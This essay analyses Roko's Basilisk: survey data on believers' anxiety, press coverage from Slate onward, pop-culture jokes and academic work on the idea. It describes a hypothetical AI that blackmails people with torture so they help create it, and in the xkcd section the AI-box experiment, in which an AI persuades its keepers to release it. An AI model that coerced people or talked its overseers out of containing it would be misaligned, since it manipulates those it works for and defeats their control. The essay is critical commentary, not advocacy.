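| Question | Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you know what Roko's Basilisk thought experiment is?" | Yes | 73.2% | 1,521 |
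| | Had heard of it but didn't know what it was | 7.6% | 158 |
| | No | 19.2% | 398 |
| "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?" | Yes | 5.1% | 75 |
| | Correct, but the conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 23.1% | 339 |
| | No | 71.8% | 1,055 |
| "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" | Yes | 8.8% | 142 |
| | Yes, but only as someone who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
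| | No | 79.4% | 1,275 |

Of the 28% of respondents who gave either kind of "yes" to the second question, most thought that the conclusion did not apply for one reason or another. It would therefore be misleading to say that 28% believed in the basilisk.

Even the 5% is doubtful. Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the thought experiment was. In most surveys a few people will agree to almost anything, and the organiser regretted not having asked whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, which would have shown how many such people there were. Only about half of the 75 thought that ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is strange if they really believed that an AI would punish them. On the other hand, believers may have skipped the question or lied out of embarrassment. (Among all respondents, 253 thought such ideas were dangerous because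 they make everyone involved look foolish, while 199 saw a danger in the decision theory.)

Even a second of unease would count under the anxiety question. Another question asked for the longest time people had spent worrying, and 1,518 people answered it. Of these, 714 had not worried at all, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and 93 had worried for a day or longer. Twenty-five of those 93 had worried for at least a week, including four who answered "years".

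The organiser concluded that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour. This calculation seems to have included people who never worried. Without them, the figure is 711 out of 804, or 88%. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because 804 people reported spending time worrying but only 331 reported ever having felt anxious. Many of those who chose "a few seconds" or "a minute" may have meant only that they had thought about the basilisk.

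RationalWiki's editors cite the anxiety figures as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern", though they note that the sample was self-selected. But those figures come from a question about whether people had *ever* felt anxious. The relevant figures for ongoing concern come from a separate question about current worry, and they are much smaller. Twenty-nine people (1.8%) said yes, and another 60 (3.7%) said yes but only because they worry about everything.

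Assuming the respondents answered honestly, it is reasonable to conclude from the survey that at least a few LessWrong users had worried about the basilisk for months. The survey can't show what share of LessWrong readers or of the public this was, because the respondents selected themselves. The bias could go either way. People whom the idea had badly frightened may have left the community and never seen the survey, while people who found the affair entertaining may have been especially keen to answer. The survey also can't show that the basilisk caused lasting anxiety in people who would otherwise have been calm. Respondents who reported an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have felt anxious about it, as one would expect with almost any frightening idea.

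The survey is also relevant to the suspicion that the basilisk helped fundraising. People who had worried about it were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The organiser's explanation was that people who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to donate and to worry about this particular risk. That seems more plausible than donations made out of fear, since the most common gift among those who had worried was ten dollars, while Roko's AI demanded everything they could spare. The 75 believers gave a combined $6,601, about 5% of the total, which was roughly their share of the respondents.

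### Does a rebuttal help?

The people who emailed RationalWiki had already encountered the idea, so keeping quiet about it could no longer protect them, but a rebuttal might help. In 2014 the editor who started the article reported receiving no such emails since writing it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the article helped, because people who could read it had less reason to email the editors, whether or not it calmed them.

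The article is poorly arranged for reassuring frightened readers. Its summary, near the top, says that merely reading it "opens you up to hypothetical punishment from the hypothetical superintelligence". This is a fair description of the thought experiment, but the section meant to help comes only after thousands of words about decision theory and forum quarrels.

Raemon doubts that explanation helps much anyway. Worried users typically get a reasonable answer, then ask about a special case it didn't cover. To Raemon, each round of questions seems to keep the worry going. One reader in *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal ...* wasn't reassured by the point that nobody can predict how superintelligences would bargain, and replied that people can still predict some things about the future with low but not negligible confidence.

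The reassurances can also be alarming. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why the basilisk fails. In it, he writes that there are further obstacles he won't discuss, in case the reasoning he has given contains a flaw. A calm reader may take this for ordinary caution, but someone hunting for a loophole learns that there might be one. Raemon also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would reach agreements through arguments and proofs about each other, because detailed simulations take so much computation. The person who had worried for ten months replied there that this made the idea scarier. That is understandable, since the difficulty of simulating anyone had been one of the comforting objections.

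Raemon adds that thinking about such threats is either dangerous, in which case people should stop, or harmless, in which case worrying is a waste of time. This is sensible advice for someone who has only just heard of the basilisk, but it doesn't address the same commenter's main fear, which was of having already thought about it in too much detail. Yudkowsky's point that nobody knows enough to become a target, even by trying, would address that fear better.

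Moderators hear mostly from people the rebuttals did not help, because someone who reads one and feels better has little reason to post about it. These examples therefore don't show that rebuttals usually fail. Raemon admits to not knowing what works, and to never having seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

The two sites largely agree on practical advice. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, and a therapist if the worry persists. He also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, to understand it well enough to move on. RationalWiki's editors suggest therapy and spending time with reasonable people, "though possibly not philosophers". None of this requires answering every version of the argument.

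The case against publishing a rebuttal is that it introduces the idea to people who would otherwise never have heard of it. In the survey, about 1.6% of those who answered the question on duration had worried for a week or longer. At that rate, about 16 of every thousand people who learned of the basilisk from RationalWiki would worry for that long. The real number is probably lower, since most people don't share the assumptions about copies and decision theory that made the threat seem plausible on LessWrong. But a popular article has many thousands of readers, so even at a much lower rate, the harm could outweigh the benefit to the few who had written in.

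A rebuttal can introduce people to the basilisk, and how many depends on where it appears. Someone who searches for "Roko's basilisk" has already heard of it, so a page under that name does little harm and may do some good, particularly if the reassurance comes first. RationalWiki explained the threat in its general article on LessWrong, which is harder to defend because it reached people who only wanted to know what the forum was. LessWrong's moderators have had trouble writing even a page for people who are already worried. Other users scored Raemon's post so poorly that Raemon was unsure whether to send it to the newcomers it was written for.

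## The 2014 Slate article and the replies to it

In July 2014 the online magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", by its technology columnist David Auerbach. The article is entertaining, and many of its readers had presumably never heard of the forum LessWrong. Most of its mistakes make the AI seem more frightening or the forum seem more gullible. It also contains a serious complaint about money and morality that has little to do with the basilisk.

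Auerbach opens with a warning that reading on "may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment". He compares the basilisk to internet horror stories such as Slender Man and to the cursed videotape in the film *The Ring*, and asks readers whether they are sure they want to continue. He tells them near the end that the basilisk "poses you no threat" unless they accept the theories behind it, so anyone who stopped early saw the warning but not this reassurance.

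### How Auerbach explained the argument

Auerbach bases his explanation on Newcomb's problem, with an alien who offers the two boxes and a supercomputer that predicts the choice. He reports that timeless decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, then adds a twist adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the alien first opens that box and shows you that it is empty. According to Auerbach, the theory still tells you to leave the $1,000 in the other box. The supercomputer had to simulate you to make its prediction, so you might be the simulation, in which case your refusal earns the real you the million.

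He then asks readers to imagine that the basilisk is running the simulation and offers two boxes of its own. Taking both means devoting your life to building the basilisk, while taking only the second means eternal torment, because the basilisk would rather you took both.

Roko's own argument never used the idea that the reader might be a simulation, which, according to RationalWiki, came from Stuart Armstrong's post five months earlier. The comparison with Newcomb's problem also hides an important difference. Newcomb's predictor doesn't care which boxes you take, whereas a blackmailer wants something from you and has a reason to threaten you only if the threat will work. Auerbach noticed this, writing that "the problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you", since it would blackmail only people who would give in. The obvious next step is to not give in, and Yudkowsky had recommended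 this in the comment that Auerbach quotes, but Auerbach left that part out.

He also calls timeless decision theory "a critical article of faith" on LessWrong. That description doesn't seem to fit Yudkowsky, who certainly believed in the theory but wrote in his 2010 comment of waiting for "a better worked-out version".

### The article and the 2010 record

Auerbach calls the AI "evil" at the start of his article and "somewhat malevolent" a few paragraphs later. Roko's AI was benevolent, and punished people to save more lives. Auerbach comes much closer to Roko's version in his closing joke, in which Yudkowsky merges with a superintelligence and tortures a Slate columnist because the article has delayed friendly AI. A well-meaning utilitarian who hurts a few people for everyone else's benefit is more or less what Roko was worried about, but Auerbach doesn't make the connection.

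Auerbach also exaggerates who is in danger. His opening puts anyone who thinks about the basilisk too hard at risk, whereas Roko's main targets were people who knew about existential risk and gave less than they could. Auerbach's version has some basis, because Roko did suggest that the AI would be especially interested in people who had thought about the argument, as they would be better at simulating its code in their heads. But even they were supposed to be safe if they gave everything.

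Auerbach's least accurate sentence is probably the one in which he attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that Roko's idea gave several users nightmares and pushed them "to the point of breakdown". Roko was the one who reported nightmares, and only in one person, who had them before the post existed. Yudkowsky copied Roko's sentence at the top of his reply, which may explain the confusion. Yudkowsky did say he was removing the post partly so that it wouldn't give people nightmares, and he referred to psychological damage in his deletion notice, but he didn't mention a breakdown in either text. That detail may come from the rumour in the New York *Observer*.

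Auerbach quotes the start of Yudkowsky's reply, then skips to the end, where Yudkowsky calls the post stupid. The LessWrong wiki has the full reply. The missing part includes Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail and his doubt that anyone foolish enough to think about blackmailers in detail would know enough to put themselves at risk. He added, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail." These sentences make him sound less frightened. But Auerbach also cut a note in which Yudkowsky explained the capital letters by saying that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". That note would have suited the article well, so the cuts look like ordinary shortening rather than an attempt to mislead.

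A quotation from Roko lost some of its meaning in the same way. Auerbach writes that Roko blamed LessWrong for the idea, and quotes Roko's wish never to have come across "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm". In the full sentence, Roko first regrets following an internet link that led to transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, and at the end mentions "inattention, uncautiousness and/or stupidity". The sentence does not name LessWrong. Roko may well have had the site in mind, but clearly accepted some of the blame.

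At the start of the article, Auerbach says that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it", without making clear whether "it" means the basilisk or the wider set of ideas. Later he says only that at least some LessWrong members accept all the premises. He names no believer in either place. He quotes his wife on Newcomb's problem and a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism", but the only LessWrong users he quotes are Yudkowsky and Roko.

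Auerbach could have named at least one person. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, had written in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". The more careful of Auerbach's two claims has therefore held up fairly well. It gets a little more support from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, in which 75 people called the argument correct. If his other claim, about the rich and influential, referred to the basilisk, nothing in the article supports it.

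Auerbach explained the reason for the ban better than many of the writers who followed him. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought the idea was dangerous, not that the AI existed or would exist. This is close to Yudkowsky's own account, in which he feared some unknown variant of the argument. But Auerbach didn't mention that Yudkowsky thought Roko's basilisk wouldn't work, which was easy to find out. RationalWiki had been reporting it, and a post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), had repeated it a month before his article.

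Auerbach's serious complaint was less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", especially when they had money from technology investors such as Peter Thiel. His example was Yudkowsky's argument that it is better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a vast enough number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Yudkowsky did argue this, and it is reasonable to be uneasy about rich people funding someone who thinks that way. However, the events of July 2010 are poor evidence for the complaint. Auerbach accused Yudkowsky of being willing to let a few people suffer for the many and of being convinced of his own infallibility, but Yudkowsky had deleted the post partly to protect a few readers, and his comment conceded that his decision theory still needed work.

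### Other coverage in 2014 and 2015

The idea that the whole forum believed in the basilisk was older than the Slate article. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote of an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it for its users' sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor compared the idea to H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu. Auerbach also brought up Lovecraft, reporting that Yudkowsky had compared the thought experiment to the Necronomicon, Lovecraft's imaginary book of evil spells.

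The Slate article's dare to the reader had also appeared earlier, in the MetaFilter post. That post copied several sentences from RationalWiki and then told anyone new to the subject that they, or a perfect future simulation of them, might now be in danger of eternal torture.

Later retellings changed the story in different ways. Rob Bensinger quoted two of them in his October 2015 post announcing the end of LessWrong's ban. Business Insider concluded that "you better help the robots make the world a better place", because they will kill you if they discover that you didn't. The AI is well-meaning again in this version, so the writer probably had a source besides Slate, but death has replaced torture and the threat is no longer aimed at donors. The website Outer Places described Roko as "claiming that we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI", when in fact he wanted people not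 to build it.

Some readers found the whole thing funny. When somebody reposted Auerbach's article on Dakka Dakka, a forum for tabletop wargamers, four people replied and none seemed frightened. One called it a textbook case of forgetting that a model is only a model, and thought it hilarious that people had had nightmares. The claim about nightmares was the article's shakiest, yet this reader believed it while dismissing everything else. Another had no patience with Newcomb's problem, arguing that nobody has ever complained about getting a thousand dollars for opening a box.

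### Bensinger's corrections

Bensinger mainly objected that LessWrong users had not generally accepted Roko's argument, and that Auerbach skipped the question of how many had. He also objected to the article's description of users as "freaked out". That phrase appears in the article's subtitle, which *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* includes in its reference list, but not in the body, so an editor may have written it.

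The correction is right about most users, but it makes the original discussion sound calmer than it was. According to RationalWiki, some commenters in 2010 complained that reading the post had made their punishment more likely. After the deletion, a few users who had read it urged others not to look for it. These people were worried, whether or not they thought Roko had got the details right. The LessWrong wiki also goes slightly too far when it says that nobody has produced evidence of serious concern among users apart from the moderation itself. It quotes a remark by the user Gwern that seems about right: "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously".

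One commenter objected that Bensinger's account was incomplete. Even if nobody accepted Roko's exact argument, the commenter wrote, many users thought something similar was plausible, and Yudkowsky believed this strongly enough to ban the subject. Bensinger replied that many users did hold unusual views about AI and decision theory, and that critics were free to attack those views. But he argued that someone could be wrong about Newcomb's problem without panicking about the basilisk, and Auerbach had reported panic. Bensinger was right about this, though the objection does apply to Yudkowsky, who was worried about variants of the argument.

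Some later critics avoid the problem by making arguments that don't depend on people believing in the basilisk. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* acknowledges that some people who worry about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists attribute to a superintelligence. This criticism is fairer than Auerbach's, but it would be simpler to quote rationalists' own extensive writing about superintelligence.

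Bensinger took the "referendum on autism" line to mean that many users accepted Roko's reasoning because they were autistic. The organiser of the 2016 survey tried to test this and found that autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, though the link with anxiety disorders was much stronger. However, this comparison was about anxiety, while Auerbach's friend was talking about belief.

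Bensinger also pointed out that Roko had meant the threat of torture as a reason not to build the AI, whereas many writers had turned it into a reason to donate. He compared the mistake to hearing "if P, then Q" and assuming that the speaker believes P and wants you to accept Q, when the speaker may be pointing out that Q is absurd. He added that websites kept describing the basilisk as an argument people used to raise money, without giving an example of anyone doing so. He thought they had picked up the claim from RationalWiki and from one another. This is a serious accusation to repeat without evidence, because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a website where someone once posted one.

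This correction is right about Roko's advice to the institute, which was to change its plans. But Roko's lottery scheme also offered individual donors a way to satisfy the AI cheaply, and Bensinger's statement that "the opposite is true" fits that part less well.

Bensinger was less fair to Auerbach about decision theory. He complained that informal articles on Slate and RationalWiki could leave readers thinking that only hobbyists cared about such questions, and compared this to introducing string theory to the public by mocking the members of a recreational physics forum. But Auerbach did write that Newcomb's problem "has baffled no end of decision theorists", and that nobody had resolved it. He did not convey that academics were also looking for alternatives to causal decision theory, so a reader could easily conclude that only LessWrong had any use for one.

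### What later articles kept

The most widespread correction is that the AI was supposed to be benevolent. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), on the network Freethought Blogs, describes it that way and notes that it's unclear how seriously LessWrong ever took the idea. James Felton's 2025 article for IFLScience quotes Roko's phrase "positive singularity". This doesn't prove that the writers had read Bensinger, since RationalWiki also described the AI as benevolent.

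Some old mistakes remained despite the improvements. Felton quoted Roko's sentence about the person with nightmares as Yudkowsky's. A commenter on Bensinger's post had made the same mistake in 2015, citing the sentence as evidence that Yudkowsky was scared, and Bensinger had explained that Yudkowsky was only quoting Roko. In his introduction, Felton also called the ban brief, although it lasted more than five years.

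The website Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* cites Slate for the claim that the post caused uproar and stress among users, and ends its quotation of Roko's regret at the same word as Auerbach did. The Conversation also used Newcomb's problem but said the paradox lay in whether the player believes the supercomputer is infallible. The difficulty is instead that both choices have good arguments behind them, even when the predictor is extremely reliable.

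Auerbach has been misquoted too. He wrote that "to them", meaning Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users, the singularity would bring about "the machine equivalent of God itself". A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article presents this as Auerbach's own opinion and applies it to the basilisk as well. The same article reports that Yudkowsky called the basilisk "a genuinely dangerous thought", which is a defensible reading of his 2010 comment. In that comment, he wrote that one has to be really clever to come up with such a thought, and that he was disheartened that people clever enough to do so couldn't keep quiet about it. It is hard to see in those words his later explanation that Roko's version was obviously wrong.

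### Why the story suited the press

RationalWiki's editors call the basilisk "a reliable space-filler for journalists" writing about LessWrong. The ban let those journalists present it as a secret, and discouraged the people who knew the subject best from publishing anything that would make it sound less exciting. Bensinger accepted that LessWrong's moderators deserved much of the blame for the resulting mythology.

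The supposed danger of reading about the basilisk gave writers an easy way to open an article. *Redux*, an article on the science writers' blog The Last Word on Nothing, has the heading "You can't unsee this blog post", and IFLScience's headline describes the basilisk as a thought experiment "you might regret reading about". Someone who believed the warning would be unlikely to publish the article, so most readers can enjoy it as a joke and play it on their friends. RationalWiki quotes a man who compared the basilisk to The Game, which players lose whenever they think of it, and who had retweeted the idea so that all his friends would lose too. The LessWrong wiki's editors similarly compare it to the horror stories and shocking links that people send each other as pranks.

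The joke works less well on anxious people. Grunge's writer asks readers "susceptible to existential dread" to stop reading and insists that the request is sincere, but the article's headline is about a thought experiment that could enslave the human race.

Yudkowsky's anger also helped journalists because the argument takes a long time to explain, and readers didn't need to understand timeless decision theory to enjoy a well-known advocate of rationality calling someone an idiot in capital letters. It made looking for believers seem unnecessary, because it was natural to assume that he was one. If he had posted a calm refutation instead, Auerbach would have had much less to quote and would probably have had to ask some LessWrong users what they thought.

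## Musk, Grimes and the basilisk in popular culture

On 21 November 2014, four months after the Slate article, the basilisk appeared in the xkcd webcomic *AI-Box Experiment*. The comic is mostly about a different idea, Yudkowsky's argument that locking a superintelligent AI inside a sealed computer would not make it safe, because it could talk its keepers into releasing it. To demonstrate this, he played the AI against people who had bet money that they would never let him out. He persuaded some of them to release him, but has refused to explain how.

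In the comic, a character called Black Hat shakes the AI out of its box, and the AI asks him to put it back. He refuses until it emits a blinding light and repeats the request in capitals. The basilisk appears only in the hover text, an extra joke shown when readers rest the mouse on the picture. The cartoonist, Randall Munroe, uses it to announce plans for a superintelligence that will forever torture anyone who hasn't mocked "the Roko's Basilisk people".

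Munroe didn't explain the reference, so a newcomer would learn only that such people exist and are ridiculous. *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on the fan wiki explain xkcd, says that a future AI might resurrect and torture people who realised it might exist but didn't work to create it. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out that the AI was benevolent and that Roko was arguing against building it.

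Munroe's joke is also a decent objection to the argument. An AI that punishes people for taking the basilisk seriously is a rival to one that punishes people for ignoring it, and Yudkowsky had made much the same point about rival AIs in 2010.

LessWrong users were divided about the attention. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one complained that the first rule of basilisks is not to make thousands of people google them. Another was annoyed that many readers would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside a much less worthwhile idea that they were invited to mock. Yudkowsky criticized the design of the comic's AI, since an AI determined to stay in its box might manipulate the outside world to keep itself there. There was also a proposal to sell plush basilisks to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the theory that critics would warm to people who could laugh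 at themselves, and at least two users said they would buy one.

### The rococo pun

A year later, the Canadian musician Grimes made her own basilisk joke in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She played several characters in it, which she described in Fuse's *Grimes Explains the 4 Characters in Her "Flesh Without Blood" Video* (2015). One was "Rococo Basilisk" (Fuse misspelled the name), who is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and is also a bit like Marie Antoinette. The name is a pun on rococo, the ornate French style of the 18th century.

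Grimes named the victim after the basilisk and didn't say why the AI was torturing her. But Marie Antoinette is a fitting choice, because a rich woman who is ruined after spending her money on herself has more in common with Roko's donors than the victims in most later versions do.

The pun became celebrity news on 7 May 2018, when Grimes and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, attended the Met Gala in New York as a couple. An unnamed source told the gossip column Page Six, in a story reprinted as Fox News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes*, that Musk had been planning to tweet the same joke, discovered that Grimes had made it three years earlier, and got in touch. According to a longer extract in Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018), Grimes said nobody had understood the joke until then. On the day of the gala, Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk" and then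 a link to Wikipedia's page on rococo, as Stereogum's *The Week Grimes And Elon Musk Broke The Internet* (2018) noted. The tweet confirms that he liked the pun, but the story of how they met depends on the unnamed source.

Page Six explained the basilisk as a future in which AI rules the world and could punish people who did not help it into existence. This is pretty good for a gossip column, since it doesn't call the AI evil or say it would torture anyone forever, but it doesn't explain why the AI would punish people. Stereogum's writer admitted to not understanding any of it. The Conversation was unusual in mentioning blackmail and Newcomb's problem.

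Later accounts were less precise. When the couple separated, Vice's *Elon Musk and Grimes Break Up* called the basilisk a thought experiment about "killer AI", although the AI's purpose was to stop people dying. The article also said Grimes had tweeted the pun, when she had put it in a video. Lifestyle.INQ's *Where were you when Elon Musk and Grimes became a thing?* cast the AI as a god.

Grimes returned to the subject later in 2018 with the song "We Appreciate Power". Her label, 4AD, said she had written it from the viewpoint of a propaganda group for AI. Business Insider quoted the label's promise that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported the message and "be less likely to delete your offspring". A writer for Paper recognised the basilisk in this, but described it as an AI that tortures people who try to halt or slow its progress. That version would spare someone who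 did nothing, whereas Roko's AI punished its own supporters for doing too little.

The song also promises a reward, with Grimes singing that AI "will reward us when it reigns", while Roko offered donors only an escape from punishment. Listeners have to give only a few minutes of their time, not all their disposable income, which is closer to Roko's lottery ticket than to the original threat. TIME reported that some fans took the lyric as flippant, but said Grimes seemed to have since become more devoted to the idea of AI overlords.

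### Television, fiction and a newsletter

About two weeks before the Met Gala, the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* used the basilisk as a plot device. Investors push Richard, who runs a startup called Pied Piper, into working with an AI company, and his engineer Gilfoyle is worried (Noakes, 2018, *Silicon Valley Season 5 Episode 5*). Gilfoyle then changes his mind, reasoning that if an all-powerful AI is inevitable, it will "punish those of us who did not help them get there". He decides to be a "helpful idiot" and asks Richard to confirm his help by email so that there is a record (TheWrap, *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check*).

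The email is a good joke, and it removes the strangest part of Roko's argument. Gilfoyle's overlords don't need to predict anyone or run copies of the dead, because they can read old messages to decide whom to punish. Viewers could follow this without any decision theory, but the joke doesn't explain what the overlords would gain from punishing people after they had already won. Gilfoyle also calls the AI inevitable, and if it will arrive on the same day whatever he does, it gains nothing by frightening him.

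TheWrap's article describes a malevolent AI that wants to eliminate every risk to its existence, including the humans who created it. This motive makes the account worse, because it would give people a very good reason not to help the AI.

The name "Roko" has also shifted from the person who proposed the basilisk to the AI itself, much as people call Frankenstein's monster Frankenstein. The AI narrates *Roko Q&A* in The Roko Report, a comic newsletter that started in late 2024. This Roko is a malevolent AI that sells advertising, can reach into the past, and punishes anyone who tries to prevent its emergence.

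In July 2026, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quoted Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who regards the basilisk as an unhinged belief about what a superintelligence could do. Brown takes his explanation from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI offers not to torture a perfect copy of your mind if you work to bring the AI into existence quickly. That passage includes the copies, which the television version left out, but doesn't mention that the AI was trying to save lives.

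### Singler's research

Morrow (2018) noticed in *‘Silicon Valley,’ Season 5, Episode 4* that the episode before Gilfoyle's made fun of people who laugh at the creation story in Genesis but are ready to bow to robot overlords. Bhuvad (2018), in *Silicon Valley season 5, episode 5 recap*, enjoyed seeing Gilfoyle's "God-fearing side". By then, Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, was studying the same resemblance between religion and beliefs about AI.

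In *Don't read this post*, Singler (2016) announced a paper on how people on forums such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between themselves and religion while using arguments that look theological. She did not plan to debate whether Roko's argument was valid. In the finished paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she classifies the expectation of a superintelligence with its own aims as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in activities that participants consider secular.

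Singler's later article, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, compares two groups. Her example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference of around 60 people, mostly young white men, at a British university. In a discussion for newcomers, she suggested that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied. Her example of despair was LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting. She kept its contributors anonymous, apart from Yudkowsky.

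To explain the fear, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who analysed dirt and taboo as "matter out of place". Singler proposes that AI makes people anxious because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one, which she calls "mind out of place". The basilisk is an extreme case because people are already responding to it though it doesn't exist yet. This seems a plausible account of why the idea can feel eerie even to someone who thinks the logic is bad.

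Her evidence that the basilisk caused despair is thinner. She relies on Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage, which gave no numbers. As an example of the basilisk's influence on people's decisions, she quotes a Twitter exchange from June 2018 in which someone chooses not to have children if every child born from then on would suffer at the hands of an AI "in a Roko's basilisk way". That answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show that anyone gave up having children. Forums are useful for learning how people write about their fears, but the 2016 survey is a better guide to how many people have them.

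### Is it hell?

Some LessWrong users saw the resemblance to Christianity themselves, and Singler reports that a few said they had already heard about the basilisk as children in Sunday school. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* makes the comparison at length. In both cases, a benevolent, all-powerful being will torture you forever if you hear about it and don't support its plans. The parallel extends to people who never hear about it, since Christians have long argued about what happens to those whom no missionary reached.

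However, the retellings made the basilisk story much more like Christian hell. Roko threatened donors with a "living hell", which need not last forever, but Grimes, Munroe and many journalists made the torment eternal.

The comparison with religion also fits poorly when it comes to preaching. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls the basilisk "AI hell" and says it comes with a need to convert every nonbeliever. But people who feared the idea generally wanted others not to hear about it. *Roko's Wager* (2022), a short story by Ben Roth in Sci Phi Journal, describes this better as "reverse-evangelism", since its believers are obliged to withhold their news, unlike Christians who feel obliged to share the good news with everyone. The MIT Press Reader's view has some merit, because a believer who cared only about pleasing the AI would have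 a reason to recruit. In Roth's story, enough engineers hear of the threat anyway, take it seriously, and build the AI.

A more important difference is the reason for the punishment. Preachers who warn of hell usually hold that sinners deserve it. Roko's AI would punish the donors to get more money out of them, which he admitted would be unjust. If nobody responded to the threat, the AI would have no reason to carry it out, while a God who punishes sin would still have one. So refusing to respond makes some sense as a defence against the basilisk, but it would be a very bad response to such a God.

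None of this shows whether the AI is possible. An argument can resemble a religious one and still be right, and Singler was careful not to use the resemblance as a refutation. In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, Isbrücker (2024) raises the separate worry that concentrating on the most extreme utopias and disasters, as such stories do, may obscure larger facts about the technology.

### What the jokes did

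Nobody seems to have published search or readership figures that show which of these events sent the most people looking for the basilisk. Monthly search figures might not separate the *Silicon Valley* episode from the Met Gala, because the two were so close together. A LessWrong user asked in 2014 whether the xkcd comic had caused a spike in traffic. I suspect spring 2018 mattered more, because gossip columns reached people who would never have opened LessWrong. The science press also covered the story, with headlines such as *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018).

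The ridicule almost certainly made the basilisk better known, and probably less frightening to most of the people who heard of it. In March 2025 a commenter at explain xkcd described a plan to copy the basilisk and have it torture everyone who wasn't already being tortured, so that "now nobody's happy". The commenter doesn't sound terrified, but terrified people seldom comment on cartoons, and LessWrong's moderators were still hearing from frightened newcomers in 2023, after years of jokes.

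The jokes also tended to pass on the threat without giving any reason to dismiss it. Gilfoyle gave viewers a simple argument for obeying the AI, and neither Grimes's explanation nor Page Six's would help someone who found the idea convincing. The Last Word on Nothing did better by telling readers that the basilisk "is stupid" and that it was safe to keep reading, before explaining what it was.

The target of the joke probably matters too. A frightened reader can laugh along with someone who calls the idea stupid, and may even feel better. But Munroe's target was "the Roko's Basilisk people", and a reader who is lying awake over the basilisk may conclude that they are one of those people and shouldn't tell anyone.

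## How critics and reporters tied the basilisk to the rationalist community

Randall Munroe joked about "the Roko's Basilisk people", but there were hardly any such people. No organisation seems to have adopted Roko's argument, and few individuals have defended it under their own names. So the joke came to be about the rationalist community, meaning the people and groups that grew up around LessWrong and related blogs. In August 2020, *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* called the idea "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly".

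Other critics go beyond mockery because they think the episode reveals how rationalists reason and whom they obey. Since early 2025, reporters have also mentioned the basilisk in their coverage of a series of killings.

### Sandifer, Chivers and Becker

The critic Elizabeth Sandifer put the basilisk in the title of her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which she offered on Kickstarter. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement of online writers. The best known are the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, and the philosopher Nick Land. Sandifer discusses both men alongside Yudkowsky. Using Roko's post as her model, she calls an idea a "basilisk" if it follows from a thinker's own assumptions and horrifies that thinker.

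Some readers took the book as a smear on rationalists. In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Eruditorum Press), Sandifer replied that discussing Yudkowsky and neoreaction in one book doesn't make him a neoreactionary. The book also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville, and nobody concludes from this that Yarvin is a socialist. But she also wrote, "Obviously I'm insinuating something," and admitted that the title joins neoreaction to a notorious event on Yudkowsky's website.

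Her method is closer to literary criticism than to reporting. When she posted a late extract, Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, she said it might be her favourite because it showed how many subjects the book could move between. Since Yudkowsky's premises are in print, this kind of reading can show that they lead to conclusions he dislikes, but not how many LessWrong users followed him to those conclusions. Far more people will see the title than will read her explanation of it.

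The British journalist Tom Chivers talked to rationalists for his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, it was the first book-length study of the community. In *Book Review*, he called it a triumph and reported that Chivers had met many of the community's notable figures in person. Yudkowsky would only answer technical questions, over Skype. In *Book review*, a LessWrong reviewer who had been mostly an insider since 2012 called the book a "sympathetic portrayal" by a "quasi-outsider".

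Conversations with rationalists show what they are like better than one deleted post does, although people who agree to meet a journalist may not be typical and have some reason to play down an embarrassing story. Yudkowsky's condition was also unfortunate for anyone interested in the basilisk, because he could have explained the ban better than anybody, and a question about why he shouted at someone in 2010 is not really a technical one.

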